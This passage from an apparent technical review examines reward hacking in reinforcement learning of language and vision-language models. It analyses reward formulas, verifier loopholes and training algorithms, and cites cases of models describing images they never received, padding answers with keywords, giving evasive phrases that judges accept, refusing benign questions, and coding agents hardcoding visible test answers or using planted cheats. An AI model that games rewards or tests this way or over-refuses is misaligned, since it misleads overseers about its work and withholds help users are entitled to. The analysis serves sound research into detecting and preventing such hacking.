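The clearest failure is a model describing an image it never received. Asadi and colleagues wrote questions about images in 20 categories and sent them to leading models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching the images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose medical images that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro often included urgent conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma in its answers. A user whose upload had failed might not realize that the model was answering without the image.

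A final-answer reward can encourage this. Suppose the picture is missing and the model would guess correctly with probability $p$. Guessing earns $p$ on average, while admitting that there is no picture earns nothing, so guessing pays however small $p$ is. If the reward also gives $a$ for the admission, the admission pays better whenever

$$a > p$$

In ordinary training the image is always there, so the model gets no practice at noticing when it is missing. Training without the image is worse, because it rewards made-up details that happen to lead to the right answer. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) found that a first round of supervised fine-tuning without images raised later scores, but advised against making it standard practice because it encourages hallucination.

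The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, including questions with a missing image, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. OpenAI then tested the model on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, with all the charts removed. It classed 9% of the model's responses as deceptive, compared with 87% for its earlier model o3.

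The new reward may not explain the whole improvement, because the two models also differ in other ways. The test also closely resembles the training. Later results from Asadi and colleagues for GPT-5 and other models suggest the lesson may not fully carry over to other kinds of question, though the researchers may have used a different version or setting.

The improvement did not last either. Four months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported that in a similar test, GPT-5.2 Thinking was at first more willing than its predecessors to make up answers about missing images. OpenAI traced this partly to strict instructions in the prompts, such as to output only an integer, which the model followed instead of declining to answer. Such instructions are common in benchmarks and in training with final-answer rewards because they make answers easy to check. Similarly, when Asadi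 and colleagues added instructions typical of benchmark testing, most models described missing images 90% to 100% of the time.

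## How far answer checking and larger models lower the hacking rate

Comparing responses with a reference answer lowers the hacking rate, even when the comparison is crude. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, models trained with the answer-aware reward (R2) hacked less than models trained with the outcome-only reward (R1) at all four sizes. Larger models also hacked less than smaller ones under both rewards. But other studies have found that larger models hack more, particularly when exploiting the reward takes skill.

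### How R2 scores a response

For a response of $n$ words, the reward is

$$r_{R2} = 0.5\,b + 3\sqrt{c} - 0.01\,n + 0.1\cdot\mathbf{1}[n>5] - 0.3\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{repetitive}]$$

The coverage $c$ is the share of the reference answer's different words that also appear in the response. The last three terms are the same as in R1. The score $b$ for refusing or answering has new values, and R2 halves it:

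| Question | Refuse | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | −0.2 | +0.5 |

Suppose a benign question has a reference answer with 50 different words. With invented but plausible coverage figures, five responses would score as follows:

| Response | Words | Coverage | R2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague answer | 6 | 10% | 1.49 |
| Full, correct answer | 60 | 60% | 2.32 |
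| Full, wrong answer | 60 | 50% | 2.12 |
| List of words from the reference | 30 | 60% | 2.62 |
| Stock refusal | 6 | 0% | −0.71 |

R1 scores the vague answer above the full one, and R2 reverses that order. But R2 scores the wrong answer almost as high as the correct one, as in the earlier carrot example.

The word list scores highest. It has the same 30 reference words as the full answer but leaves out the 30 others, which reduces its length penalty by 0.3 points. The model doesn't have the reference, so it would have to guess the words. At 60% coverage, one more matching word adds about 0.038 points, while any added word increases the length penalty by 0.01. Adding a word therefore raises the expected score if it has more than about a one in four chance of matching, and matches on words like "the" and "is" count.

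Yao and colleagues describe keyword stuffing as a loophole in their evidence-aware reward (R3) that R2 did not have, but R2's formula allows a version of it too. The oracle's average scores rose under R2, though, so the trained models probably didn't write many keyword lists.

R2 has much less effect on the incentive to refuse than on the incentive to be vague. Without the coverage term, refusing scores higher when the chance that a question is risky exceeds 0.36, compared with 0.33 under R1. With the term included, the threshold rises to 0.42 if a suitable response covers 60% of the reference and an unsuitable one covers 10%. The coverage term therefore probably accounts for most of R2's advantage on clean data. This is an inference from the formula, and a training run without the coverage term could test it.

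### Other answer rules that models have exploited

More careful ways of checking answers also have loopholes. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025), a technical report on two vision-language models, gives examples from pilot runs in which a language model judged the answers. After more than 500 rounds of training, the model being trained answered a counting question with "a correct number between 0 and 10" and a question about speed in relativity with "a velocity very close to the speed of light". Neither phrase contradicts a typical reference answer, which may be why the judge accepted them.

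The developers then required the model to mark its final answer, and the verifier compared only the marked part with the reference. For numerical answers in maths, software checks whether the numbers match within a tolerance. Other tasks need different rules. For example, "43" and "43.0" are the same answer in maths but not when copying text from an image. For general questions about images, a model still judges any answer that fails an exact match, so it could still accept an evasive phrase as correct.

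A weak verifier for one task can also damage performance on others. In one run, the developers used a carefully tuned verifier for science and maths but weaker ones for other single-image and multi-image questions. After step 150, the science and maths reward stopped growing, and results on related benchmarks such as MathVista dropped sharply. The report attributes this to the model learning to exploit the multi-image verifier, but the run had two weak verifiers, so the cause is hard to confirm. Even so, the result suggests that an imperfect verifier can lower performance as well as slow learning.

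Object detection seems easier to check, since a program can compare the model's boxes with reference boxes. The surplus boxes in *VLM-R1* arose because this comparison was incomplete. Each training prompt listed the kinds of object in the picture along with some that were absent, and the standard scoring software ignored the absent kinds. If a photo showed a dog and a ball and the prompt also asked for a cat and a car, the model could report all four without lowering its score.

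To fix this, the researchers multiplied the detection score by

$$s = \min\left(1, \frac{L_{ref}}{L_{pred}}\right)$$

where $L_{ref}$ is the number of reference boxes and $L_{pred}$ the number the model drew. A model that drew eight boxes for two objects would keep only a quarter of its score.

They tested the 3-billion-parameter model on images from COCO, a standard detection dataset, with prompts that named all 80 kinds of object. False boxes now counted against the model. The results are in mean average precision (mAP), where higher is better:

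| Training reward | mAP |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 14.2 |
| AP50, which accepts loosely placed boxes | 11.4 |
| mAP | 11.8 |
| mAP with the penalty for surplus boxes | 21.1 |

Training with either reward that lacked the penalty left the model worse than before. This is better evidence than the R1 results that a flawed reward can create failures, because these rewards did favour correct boxes. The model trained on the same data with the penalty scored nearly twice as high as those trained without it, so further training alone can't explain the decline.

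### Results at four model sizes

Yao and colleagues trained each of their four models under both R1 and R2. The table gives the hacking rate (RHR) under each. For R2, it also gives the average change in oracle score (ROG) and the share of responses that scored below the SFT baseline's (WR). All results except those in the fourth column are for the clean data.

| Model | RHR, R1 | RHR, R2 | RHR, R2, with ambiguous questions | ROG, R2 | WR, R2 |
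|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 42.6% | 25.5% | 30.6% | +0.21 | 40.0% |
| 4B | 33.2% | 16.6% | 19.9% | +0.48 | 35.3% |
| 8B | 19.1% | 14.5% | 19.5% | +0.01 | 41.7% |
| 32B | 18.3% | 11.9% | 15.8% | +0.22 | 26.4% |

R2 has a clear advantage over R1 for the two smaller models, at about 17 percentage points each. At 8B, the difference is 4.6 points, which is within the 5.8-point margin of error. At 32B, the difference is 6.4 points, just above the 5.5-point margin. R2 does better than R1 for all four models, so the overall result is fairly secure.

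Larger models also hacked clearly less than the smallest one. Between 2B and 32B, the hacking rate fell by 24.3 points under R1 and 13.6 under R2. Most of the fall came among the smaller models. Under R1, the rate hardly changed between 8B and 32B. Under R2, almost two thirds of the fall came between 2B and 4B, and the differences among models from 4B up are too small to be clear. Part of the difference between 2B and 4B could be because the 2B model was fine-tuned using weights stored at lower precision.

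Larger models also seem to have hacked less often on ambiguous questions. If each model hacked as often on benign and risky questions as it did in the clean test, the rate on ambiguous questions would be about 40% for the 2B model and 23% for the 32B model.

A larger model may have hacked less before reinforcement learning began. Comparing R1 with R2 helps to account for this, because both versions of a model start from the same baseline. Training with R1 instead of R2 added 17.1 points of hacking at 2B but only 6.4 at 32B, so size does seem to give some protection. The protection is less obvious in relative terms, because the share of hacking that R2 removed shows no clear trend with size (40% at 2B, 50% at 4B, 24% at 8B and 35% at 32B).

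The hacking rate also makes the 32B model look better under R1 than it was. The larger size more than halved the hacking rate but reduced the average loss of quality by only about a third, from an ROG of −0.98 for the 2B model to −0.64. The 32B model's WR was 54.9%, so at least 36.6% of its responses scored lower than the baseline's without counting as hacks. It may have learned to shorten its answers without making them vague enough to be labelled hacks.

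Neither ROG nor WR improves steadily with model size under R2. Yao and colleagues suggest that scaling makes the changes more consistent, but WR was higher at 8B than at 2B. The 8B model's average score hardly changed, and an unchanged model would have the same WR if about 17% of pairs tied. R2 may therefore have had little effect on overall quality at that size.

The 32B model's average score rose under R2, although 26.4% of its responses scored lower than the baseline's, some probably by chance. Under R1, the WR was 54.9% with the same baseline and oracle, so R2 was clearly the better reward.

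A rising average can still hide a serious problem for some users. For example, a model could improve slightly at describing photos of food while getting worse at reading medicine labels. If food photos were more common in the test, the average would go up.

### Do more capable models hack more?

Wang and colleagues argue in their survey that hacking gets worse as models become more capable, contrary to the size results above. They also expect the methods to change. A weaker model might pad its answers or flatter the user, while a stronger one might learn a judge's blind spots or alter the tests meant to check its work.

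*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) provided early evidence that larger models can hack rewards more. Agents were trained with nine flawed rewards across simulations of road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game. Larger networks often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse by the intended measure. True performance fell under five of the nine rewards, and in four of those cases the agent's behaviour changed abruptly at a certain network size.

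In one traffic simulation, the aim was to shorten commutes, but the reward was the average speed of the cars. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge, so it never completed its commute. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway did not have to slow down.

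Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found a similar pattern in language models. They used GRPO to train models on programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the reward. The test system had three known weaknesses, one of which let a program return an object that counted as equal to any expected answer. They counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests but less than 10% on the full set.

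| Model | Hacking rate after training | Known hacks the model could explain |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 8% | 10% |
| 7B | 48% | 62% |
| 14B | 65% | 78% |

The researchers gave the trained models programs that were known hacks and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and what would let it pass. The last column gives the share of hacks for which a model clearly answered all three questions. The smallest model rarely did, which suggests that it hacked less because it hadn't learned how.

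Models don't always use the exploits they can explain. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 8B gave clear answers for 82% of the hacks, more than the 14B model, but had a hacking rate of 48%. Beigi and colleagues suggest that its earlier safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

In the main 14B run, the pass rate on the full tests rose to 49% around step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests reached 86%. Sustained hacking began around step 164, so a researcher who stopped the run at step 100 might have concluded that the reward worked well.

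Model size made little difference in another experiment. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions. A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, checked each answer against a list of criteria, such as whether it mentioned a particular warning. Three stronger models checked the same criteria but had no part in training.

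Of the criteria that the weak verifier had newly credited since the previous check, about 39% were initially rejected by all three stronger models. That share rose by about 25 points at every model size. The stronger models did rate the larger models' answers higher. But as training went on, a growing share of the newly credited criteria went to content that wasn't there, and that share grew just as fast in the larger models.

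Changing the verifier had a much bigger effect than increasing model size. When the 7B model trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the share stayed between 15% and 21%, with no upward trend. This verifier agreed with the stronger models on 92% of medical criteria, compared with 83% for GPT-4o-mini. In *VLM-R1*, too, the reward mattered more than size. Adding the penalty to the mAP reward raised the 3B model's result by 9.3 points, while moving from 3B to 32B with the penalty added 1.9 points.

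Tests of finished models also give mixed results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks. The agents could see tests that checked features one at a time, but not the tests that checked whether the features worked together. All the agents did well on the visible tests. More capable models had smaller gaps between their visible and hidden test results, but even the strongest had some gap.

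That gap measures more than hacking, because a weaker model may make a genuine attempt to connect the parts of a program and fail. Other cases were clearly hacking, including a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the answers to the visible tests.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by planting detectable ways to cheat in text-based games, such as a hidden file containing the solution. Across 12 models, skill was a poor predictor of how often a model cheated. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.1 won 58% and 57% of the games in which they didn't cheat, but their hacking rates were 9.5% and 25.9%. Gemma 4 31B won only 40% of such games and had a hacking rate of 9.0%.

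Comparisons between released models are hard to interpret because the models differ in training as well as ability. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In every pair, the trained model exploited flawed tasks more often, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. A capable model that hacks often may therefore do so because of its training rather than its size.

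### When size should help

Much of the disagreement makes sense if size affects both a model's ability to do the task and its ability to exploit the reward. Suppose an honest attempt earns the reward with probability $s$ and a trick earns it with probability $h$. Under the simple growth rule described earlier, honest attempts become more common relative to the trick when

$$s > h$$

Suppose a judge accepts the answer "a correct number between 0 and 10" half the time. A model that counts correctly 40% of the time gets more reward by using the phrase, and one that counts correctly 70% of the time gets more by counting. The phrase takes no skill, so a larger model gains nothing extra from it. Size should help most in this situation, which resembles R2, where a good answer usually gets more reward than a vague one.

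A larger model can't correct a reward like R1, which favours vague answers however well the model does the task. This may be why the 32B model still got worse on average. Its lower hacking rate under R1 probably comes more from better behaviour before reinforcement learning than from any change in what R1 rewards.

When a trick takes skill, $h$ also rises with model size and can rise faster than $s$. Examples include the programming exploits in Beigi and colleagues' experiment and keeping a car off the highway to raise the average speed. In Yao and colleagues' main experiments, the model could only write a response, so it had no tests or files to tamper with. Their results are therefore only weak evidence of how larger models would behave as agents with access to tests and files.

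Greater skill can also improve both the reward and performance on the real aim. In the Atari game that Pan and colleagues used, one flawed reward favoured staying alive while shooting as little as possible, although the real aim was a high score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also earned points, so their scores generally improved. A few agents instead found a bug that kept the plane at the start of the level.

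Harder tasks lower $s$, so they should make hacking more common at any model size. Roth and colleagues tested this on models that had already been trained, using three puzzles at five levels of difficulty. For most models and puzzles, cheating became more common as difficulty increased. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding models, found that models that solved more problems generally hacked less, but it could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks.

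Question difficulty could also explain Yao and colleagues' results, because they tested all four model sizes on the same questions. A question that defeats the 2B model may be easy for the 32B model, so hacking would raise the larger model's reward less. To separate size from difficulty, researchers could train each model on questions that it initially answers correctly about half the time. If the larger models still hacked less, that would be stronger evidence that size itself reduces hacking.

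## How the training algorithm changes hacking

The training algorithm can affect how far a model exploits a bad reward. Yao and colleagues rewarded models for writing one stock refusal, and models trained with GRPO exploited this reward less than those trained with RLOO, another algorithm. The researchers recommend GRPO whenever a reward may be unreliable. But the GRPO models may only have been slower to learn the refusal, and GRPO can increase the exploitation of some other loopholes.

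### A reward for one sentence

The reward in this stress test is +5 for the exact sentence "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request". Other responses that contain "sorry" or "cannot" earn +1, and everything else earns −1. Responses lose 0.5 for every five words beyond the first 15, so a helpful 60-word answer scores −5.5. The reward depends only on the response's wording, not on the risk label, so the best strategy is to refuse everything.

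Yao and colleagues trained models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters for two epochs on 500 questions and tested them on another 500. Both sets mixed benign and risky questions. They also used new SFT baselines, fine-tuned on 18,000 examples, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for R1 and R2.

### RLOO and DAPO

RLOO stands for "REINFORCE leave-one-out". Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, proposed it as a simpler way to train language models on human preferences. It compares each response with the average of the other responses in its group:

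$$A_i^{RLOO} = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j = \frac{G}{G-1}(r_i - \bar r)$$

ModelScope's *REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO)*, part of the manual for the software that Yao and colleagues used, describes two main differences between RLOO and GRPO. RLOO does not divide by the group's standard deviation, and it subtracts the KL penalty from the reward instead of applying it separately.

DAPO keeps GRPO's advantage formula but changes other parts of the training. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced it for long mathematical reasoning, drops the KL penalty and makes four main changes:

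- **Clipping:** The upper limit on the probability ratio rises from 1.2 to 1.28, so rare tokens can become common faster.
- **Sampling:** Groups in which every answer is right, or every answer is wrong, are replaced with mixed ones.
- **Token weighting:** Every token counts equally. The original GRPO gives every response equal weight, so each token in a long response counts for less.
- **Length:** A gradual penalty discourages responses that approach the length limit.

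### Results by model size

GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53% across the three model sizes, and RLOO's was 67% to 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2B to 48.5% at 4B and 45.5% at 8B.

The margin of error for 500 questions is about six points. The gap of at least 14 points between GRPO and RLOO and DAPO's fall between 2B and 4B are both well outside that margin. DAPO's further fall of three points at 8B is within it, and its lead over GRPO at 8B may be due to chance. The margin doesn't include differences between training runs.

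RLOO's rate may have stayed steady because its models had reached the maximum, which is the rate of a model that refuses everything and equals the share of benign questions. Yao and colleagues don't give that share, but they report "near-total template collapse" in their worst runs. If about two thirds of the questions were benign, the RLOO models refused almost all of the benign questions and the GRPO models still refused about three quarters of them.

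The hacking rate also makes DAPO's improvement from 2B to 8B look larger than it was. The rate fell by more than 21 points, but the share of DAPO's responses to benign questions that the oracle scored below the baseline's fell only from 78.2% to 73.9%. For RLOO, that share rose from 79.5% to 86.1%.

### Does GRPO dilute extreme rewards?

Yao and colleagues suggest that GRPO dilutes extreme rewards by dividing by the standard deviation, while RLOO does not scale them down. The table shows the advantages, ignoring the KL penalty, in four invented groups of eight responses, where one response in each group scores higher than the other seven.

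| Best response | Other seven | GRPO advantages | RLOO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence (+5) | Short answers (−1) | +2.65, −0.38 | +6.00, −0.86 |
| Near match (+1) | Short answers (−1) | +2.65, −0.38 | +2.00, −0.29 |
| Exact sentence (+5) | 60-word answers (−5.5) | +2.65, −0.38 | +10.50, −1.50 |
| 15-word answer (−1) | 20-word answers (−1.5) | +2.65, −0.38 | +0.50, −0.07 |

Under both algorithms, the best response in each group is pushed up seven times as hard as each of the others is pushed down. GRPO therefore favours the exact sentence within its group no less than RLOO does. However, GRPO gives all four groups the same weight, while RLOO gives the first group 12 times as much weight as the last. Under RLOO, a few groups containing the exact sentence can therefore dominate an update.

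RLOO's advantages are also larger overall, which could mean larger steps. The effect may be small, because most language models are trained with Adam or a similar optimiser, which largely cancels a constant multiplier on every advantage. GRPO also roughly halves the reward differences in the first group but not the KL penalty, so the same $\beta$ restrains the model about twice as much as it does under RLOO.

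Yao and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. Three further runs could do so, each changing one setting of GRPO:

| Change to GRPO | What more hacking would suggest |
|---|---|
| Remove the division by the standard deviation | The division protects the model, by whatever route |
| Divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch | The relative weight of the groups matters |
| Subtract the KL penalty from the reward | The placement of the penalty matters |

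The first version already exists as Dr. GRPO, which *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes alongside the original GRPO. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* describes the second as an option in its training software, and ModelScope has separate settings for reward scaling and the KL penalty.

Each run should continue until its reward stops rising. At 2B, RLOO reached a high reward fastest and GRPO slowest, so GRPO may have hacked less only because it was less far along when training ended. If a longer GRPO run also reached 67%, GRPO would only have delayed the collapse.

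### Why DAPO's results are hard to explain

Yao and colleagues attribute DAPO's improvement with model size to its separate clipping limits, which they think larger models can use to keep their responses diverse. But they report using a DAPO loss and a clipping range of 0.2, with all other settings the same as for GRPO. According to ModelScope's *DAPO*, that loss setting changes only the token weighting. The higher clipping limit and the replacement of uniform groups have their own settings, which Yao and colleagues don't list. Their "DAPO" was therefore probably GRPO with different token weights.

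The higher limit seems unlikely to protect against hacking. It lets a token with a probability of 1% rise to 1.28% in one update instead of 1.2%, which would help a rare stock refusal spread.

Weighting every token equally could offer some protection, because the rewarded sentence is short. If it has 10 tokens and the other seven responses have 60 each, it gets about 2% of the group's weight (10 of 430 tokens), compared with one eighth when every response counts equally. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) reports a related problem. GRPO drifted towards minimal answers, some without any reasoning, when the KL penalty was weak, and DAPO's token weighting reduced this drift.

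This would explain a lower hacking rate for DAPO at every size, but at 2B its rate was at least 14 points higher than GRPO's. Repeating the 2B run with several random seeds would show whether that result is reliable.

### From an extreme reward to ordinary ones

On benign questions in the stress test, a model can earn a high reward only by hacking. An algorithm that learns quickly will therefore look more vulnerable than one that learns slowly, even though its speed would be an advantage with a good reward. The test measures how quickly and completely a model adopts one trick, but not whether an algorithm leads the model to tricks rather than good answers when both earn rewards.

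The gap between GRPO and RLOO should also be smaller with ordinary rewards of 0 or 1. In a group of eight with mixed results, the standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the weight of one group relative to another can differ between the two algorithms by a factor of at most about 1.5. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, likewise predicts that RLOO will be "slightly cleaner, not different in kind".

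RLOO could be safer than GRPO for some rewards. In the earlier R1 example, GRPO gave a 40-word difference in length as much weight as the choice between answering and refusing. RLOO would give advantages of ±0.23 for the length and ±1.71 for the choice, so it would put much less pressure on the model to give short, vague answers. But GRPO also removes R1's stronger push to refuse risky questions, and RLOO would restore it.

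Other experiments confirm that GRPO offers no general protection. In the experiment by Moya and colleagues, GRPO replaced correct answers with copied hints. When they repeated it with a different fine-tuning mixture, the share of correct responses fell from 31.2% to 0.5%. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a task with a loophole, and the model learned to exploit the loophole under both RLOO and GRPO.

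Li and colleagues found more hacking under GRPO than under their method based on exact averages, which RLOO approaches as the number of samples grows. But for the wrong answer that was accepted on every problem, hacking rose by about 3 points under the exact method and by 60 when its learning rate was tripled, close to GRPO's 66. The amount of hacking seen under an algorithm can therefore depend heavily on its learning rate, so a fair comparison would test each algorithm at several learning rates.

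### When a stronger KL penalty helps

The KL penalty is the usual defence against drifting into strange behaviour, but it could do little against the stock refusal. If the SFT model writes that sentence once in 1,000 responses, a policy that always writes it receives a penalty of $\beta \ln(1000)$, which is about 0.28 points when $\beta$ is 0.04 and the penalty is part of the reward. The refusal scores at least six points more than an ordinary answer, so $\beta$ would have to be at least about 0.87 to cancel the gain.

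*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) tried KL weights of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 while training an 8-billion-parameter model against a judge it could exploit. A stronger judge found similar hacking at every weight. In *Right in the Right Way* (2026), models trained on a programming task with a KL penalty still hacked more than 96% of the time. The paper notes that a hacked program can reuse many words and patterns from the SFT model's normal programs, so it incurs little penalty. The paper's own method, which adds feedback from a discriminator and uses human demonstrations, lowered the rate to 1%.

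The penalty worked much better in one experiment by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, with a language model of the same size as the judge. Accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9% without a penalty and rose to 55.5% with one. In their experiments with this judge, models learned to fool it with extra brackets and made-up HTML tags.

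These results are compatible if the penalty works better against more unusual tricks. Strings of invented tags are very unlikely under the original model, so the penalty for producing them is large. Most models already produce polite refusals, so the penalty deters those less.

A stronger penalty also preserves the original model's mistakes. When Li and colleagues raised $\beta$ to 0.3, training no longer suppressed wrong answers that were accepted for only one problem, and accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

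### Penalising steep gradients

Ackermann and colleagues propose replacing the KL penalty with gradient regularisation. The gradient shows how sharply the expected reward changes when the model's parameters change slightly. Their method maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2$$

where $J$ is here the expected proxy reward, $\nabla J$ is its gradient and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The model can move far from where it started, but the penalty steers it away from regions where small changes have large effects on the reward.

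The researchers argue that many hacks depend on small changes to a response that sharply change its reward. If adding a few brackets gets a rejected answer accepted, for example, the reward changes a lot but the answer's quality hardly changes. The reward is more likely to be accurate where similar responses get similar rewards. The researchers prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions that don't strictly hold for language models, such as that responses vary continuously.

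The software estimates the penalty's effect by computing the gradient, shifting the parameters slightly along it, computing the gradient again and comparing the two. In one setup, this raised the update time from 60 to 150 milliseconds, still far less than the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the responses.

The table gives accuracy on the school maths problems:

| Verifier | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
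|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Model as judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Model as judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The gradient penalty did best in every row, and by the widest margins with the exploitable judge. The 0.5B figures are averages of three runs, so they are more reliable than the 1.5B ones. With the rule-based verifier, the unpenalised 0.5B model optimised the format reward too heavily. The gradient penalty gave slightly worse formatting but more correct answers.

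A simpler variant keeps the KL penalty but regularly replaces the frozen reference model with the current one. Ackermann and colleagues found that late in each round, once the reward has stopped rising, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the model's current responses. On a summarisation task, replacing the reference model this way raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. The method helped three of the four models tested and made little difference to the other.

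All these experiments used text-only models with at most 3 billion parameters. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that their method could favour a wrong answer if the reward around it is flat. Yao and colleagues' stock refusal may be such a case, because once all eight responses in every group are the same sentence, the advantages are zero and there is almost no gradient to penalise. The penalty might still slow the model's progress towards giving identical responses, and a run with the stress-test reward could test this.

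## Does checking visual evidence help?

No training algorithm can make up for a reward that ignores the image, but rewards that check the image have had mixed results, depending on how the check works. Yao and colleagues found slightly more hacking with a keyword check and slightly less with a vision-language model as the checker, though the two results come from different tasks. Checks that a model can't satisfy by adding words, including short questions about the image and comparisons of the reasoning behind several correct answers, have done better.

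### A reward for naming what is in the picture

For the keyword version of the evidence-aware reward (R3), Qwen3.5-397B first listed the objects, people, attributes and actions in each training image, about 19 entries on average. During training, software compares each response with this list, so no model has to examine the image again. The reward is

$$r_{R3,\,keyword} = r_{R2} + 0.75\sqrt{m} - 1.6\,u$$

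where $m$ is the share of the list that the response mentions, and $u$ is the share of the response's content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference answer. Content words exclude very short words and common ones such as "the". When the model refuses a risky question, the two added terms count for only 30% of their usual value.

Take the earlier photo of someone slicing a carrot, with the reference answer "The person is cutting a carrot on a wooden board". Suppose the list has 16 one-word entries, including "person", "carrot", "board" and "knife". The table shows what R3 adds to R2 for five responses:

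| Response | For listed words | For unsupported words | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The person is cutting a carrot" | +0.27 | 0 | +0.27 |
| "The person is cutting bread" | +0.19 | −0.53 | −0.35 |
| "The cook is slicing a carrot" | +0.19 | −1.07 | −0.88 |
| "The person is cutting a board with a carrot" | +0.32 | 0 | +0.32 |
| All 16 entries, with no sentence | +0.75 | 0 | +0.75 |

The check correctly penalises the mention of bread. But it penalises "cook" and "slicing" more heavily, although both are correct, because neither word is on the list or in the reference. It does not penalise the claim that a carrot is used to cut a board.

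The bare list scores highest. Each listed word raises the score by increasing $m$ and by making any unsupported words a smaller share of the response. If the model adds the other 15 entries to the bread answer, the total rises from −0.35 to +0.66. The extra length takes away 0.15 points, but the wrong answer still scores well above the short correct one. Even the last entry on a list of 19 adds 0.02 points, twice the length penalty for one word.

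### A judge that receives the picture

In the other version, Qwen3-VL-235B receives the image, the question and the response, and decides whether the image supports the response's main claims:

$$r_{R3,\,judge} = r_{R2} + \begin{cases} 1 & \text{grounded} \\ 0.25 & \text{partly grounded} \\ -1 & \text{not grounded} \\ 0 & \text{refusal} \end{cases}$$

This judge is warned in its prompt against responses that name objects without using them, so it should reject the bare list and the carrot used as a knife. It doesn't receive the reference answer.

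The formula has the side effect of weakening the incentive to answer benign questions for a model that often misreads pictures. Under R2, answering a benign question scores 1.25 points more than refusing it, before any credit for matching words. The formula deducts a point from an ungrounded answer and nothing from a refusal, so an ungrounded answer now scores only 0.25 points more. The keyword version has the opposite effect because a stock refusal of a benign question consists mostly of unsupported words and can lose up to 1.6 points.

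### Is the verifier's reliability what matters?

Yao and colleagues used the keyword version on their safety questions. These are the hacking rates on the clean test set:

| Model | R2 | R3 with keywords | Difference | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 25.5% | 27.7% | +2.2 points | 6.8 points |
| 4B | 16.6% | 20.0% | +3.4 points | 6.0 points |
| 8B | 14.5% | 17.2% | +2.7 points | 5.7 points |
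| 32B | 11.9% | 14.1% | +2.2 points | 5.2 points |

None of these differences is clear on its own. All four go in the same direction, but four independent results would do so about one time in eight even if the keyword check had no effect. The best evidence of harm comes from the 2B model on the set with ambiguous questions, where the rate was 30.6% under R2 and 36.7% under R3. The 6.1-point gap is just outside its margin of error of 5.8 points. The keyword check probably didn't help and may have done some harm, but it was still better than the outcome-only reward (R1) at every model size.

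The judge version, used on chart questions, lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. Yao and colleagues don't give the number of test questions, but a 1.5-point difference would need about 2,900 per model to be statistically significant.

Yao and colleagues conclude from these results that the verifier's reliability decides whether visual evidence helps. But the task changed along with the verifier, although they describe only the verifier as changing. A chart has a limited set of values and labels to check, while a safety question about a photograph may depend on what the user intends to do. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether the judge would have worked on the photographs or whether keywords would have failed on the charts.

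The final measurement also favoured the judge, because Qwen3-VL-235B was both judge and oracle. Training under this judge favours responses whose faults the model misses, and the oracle will tend to miss the same faults. Even if the true hacking rate had stayed at 12%, a rise in the oracle's miss rate from about 17% to 29% would be enough to produce the reported fall. The hacking rate also mainly reflects evasive and generic responses, so it is a poor measure of whether either version improved the reading of images.

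The conclusion may well be right. A proper test would use both verifiers on both tasks, measure how often each is wrong, and have people or a model from another family judge the results.

Word matching can also work when the words come from a more useful source, such as labelled steps in a reference solution. *StructReward* (Li, Sun and Zhao, 2026) compares each step of a response with these labelled steps, using simple rules for numbers, symbols and words. Its models were 4.0 points more accurate on average than the original Qwen3-VL models. The original models had no such training, so some of the gain may come from reinforcement learning in general. Still, the result is evidence against a blanket rule that simple matching makes models worse.

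### Short questions and written descriptions

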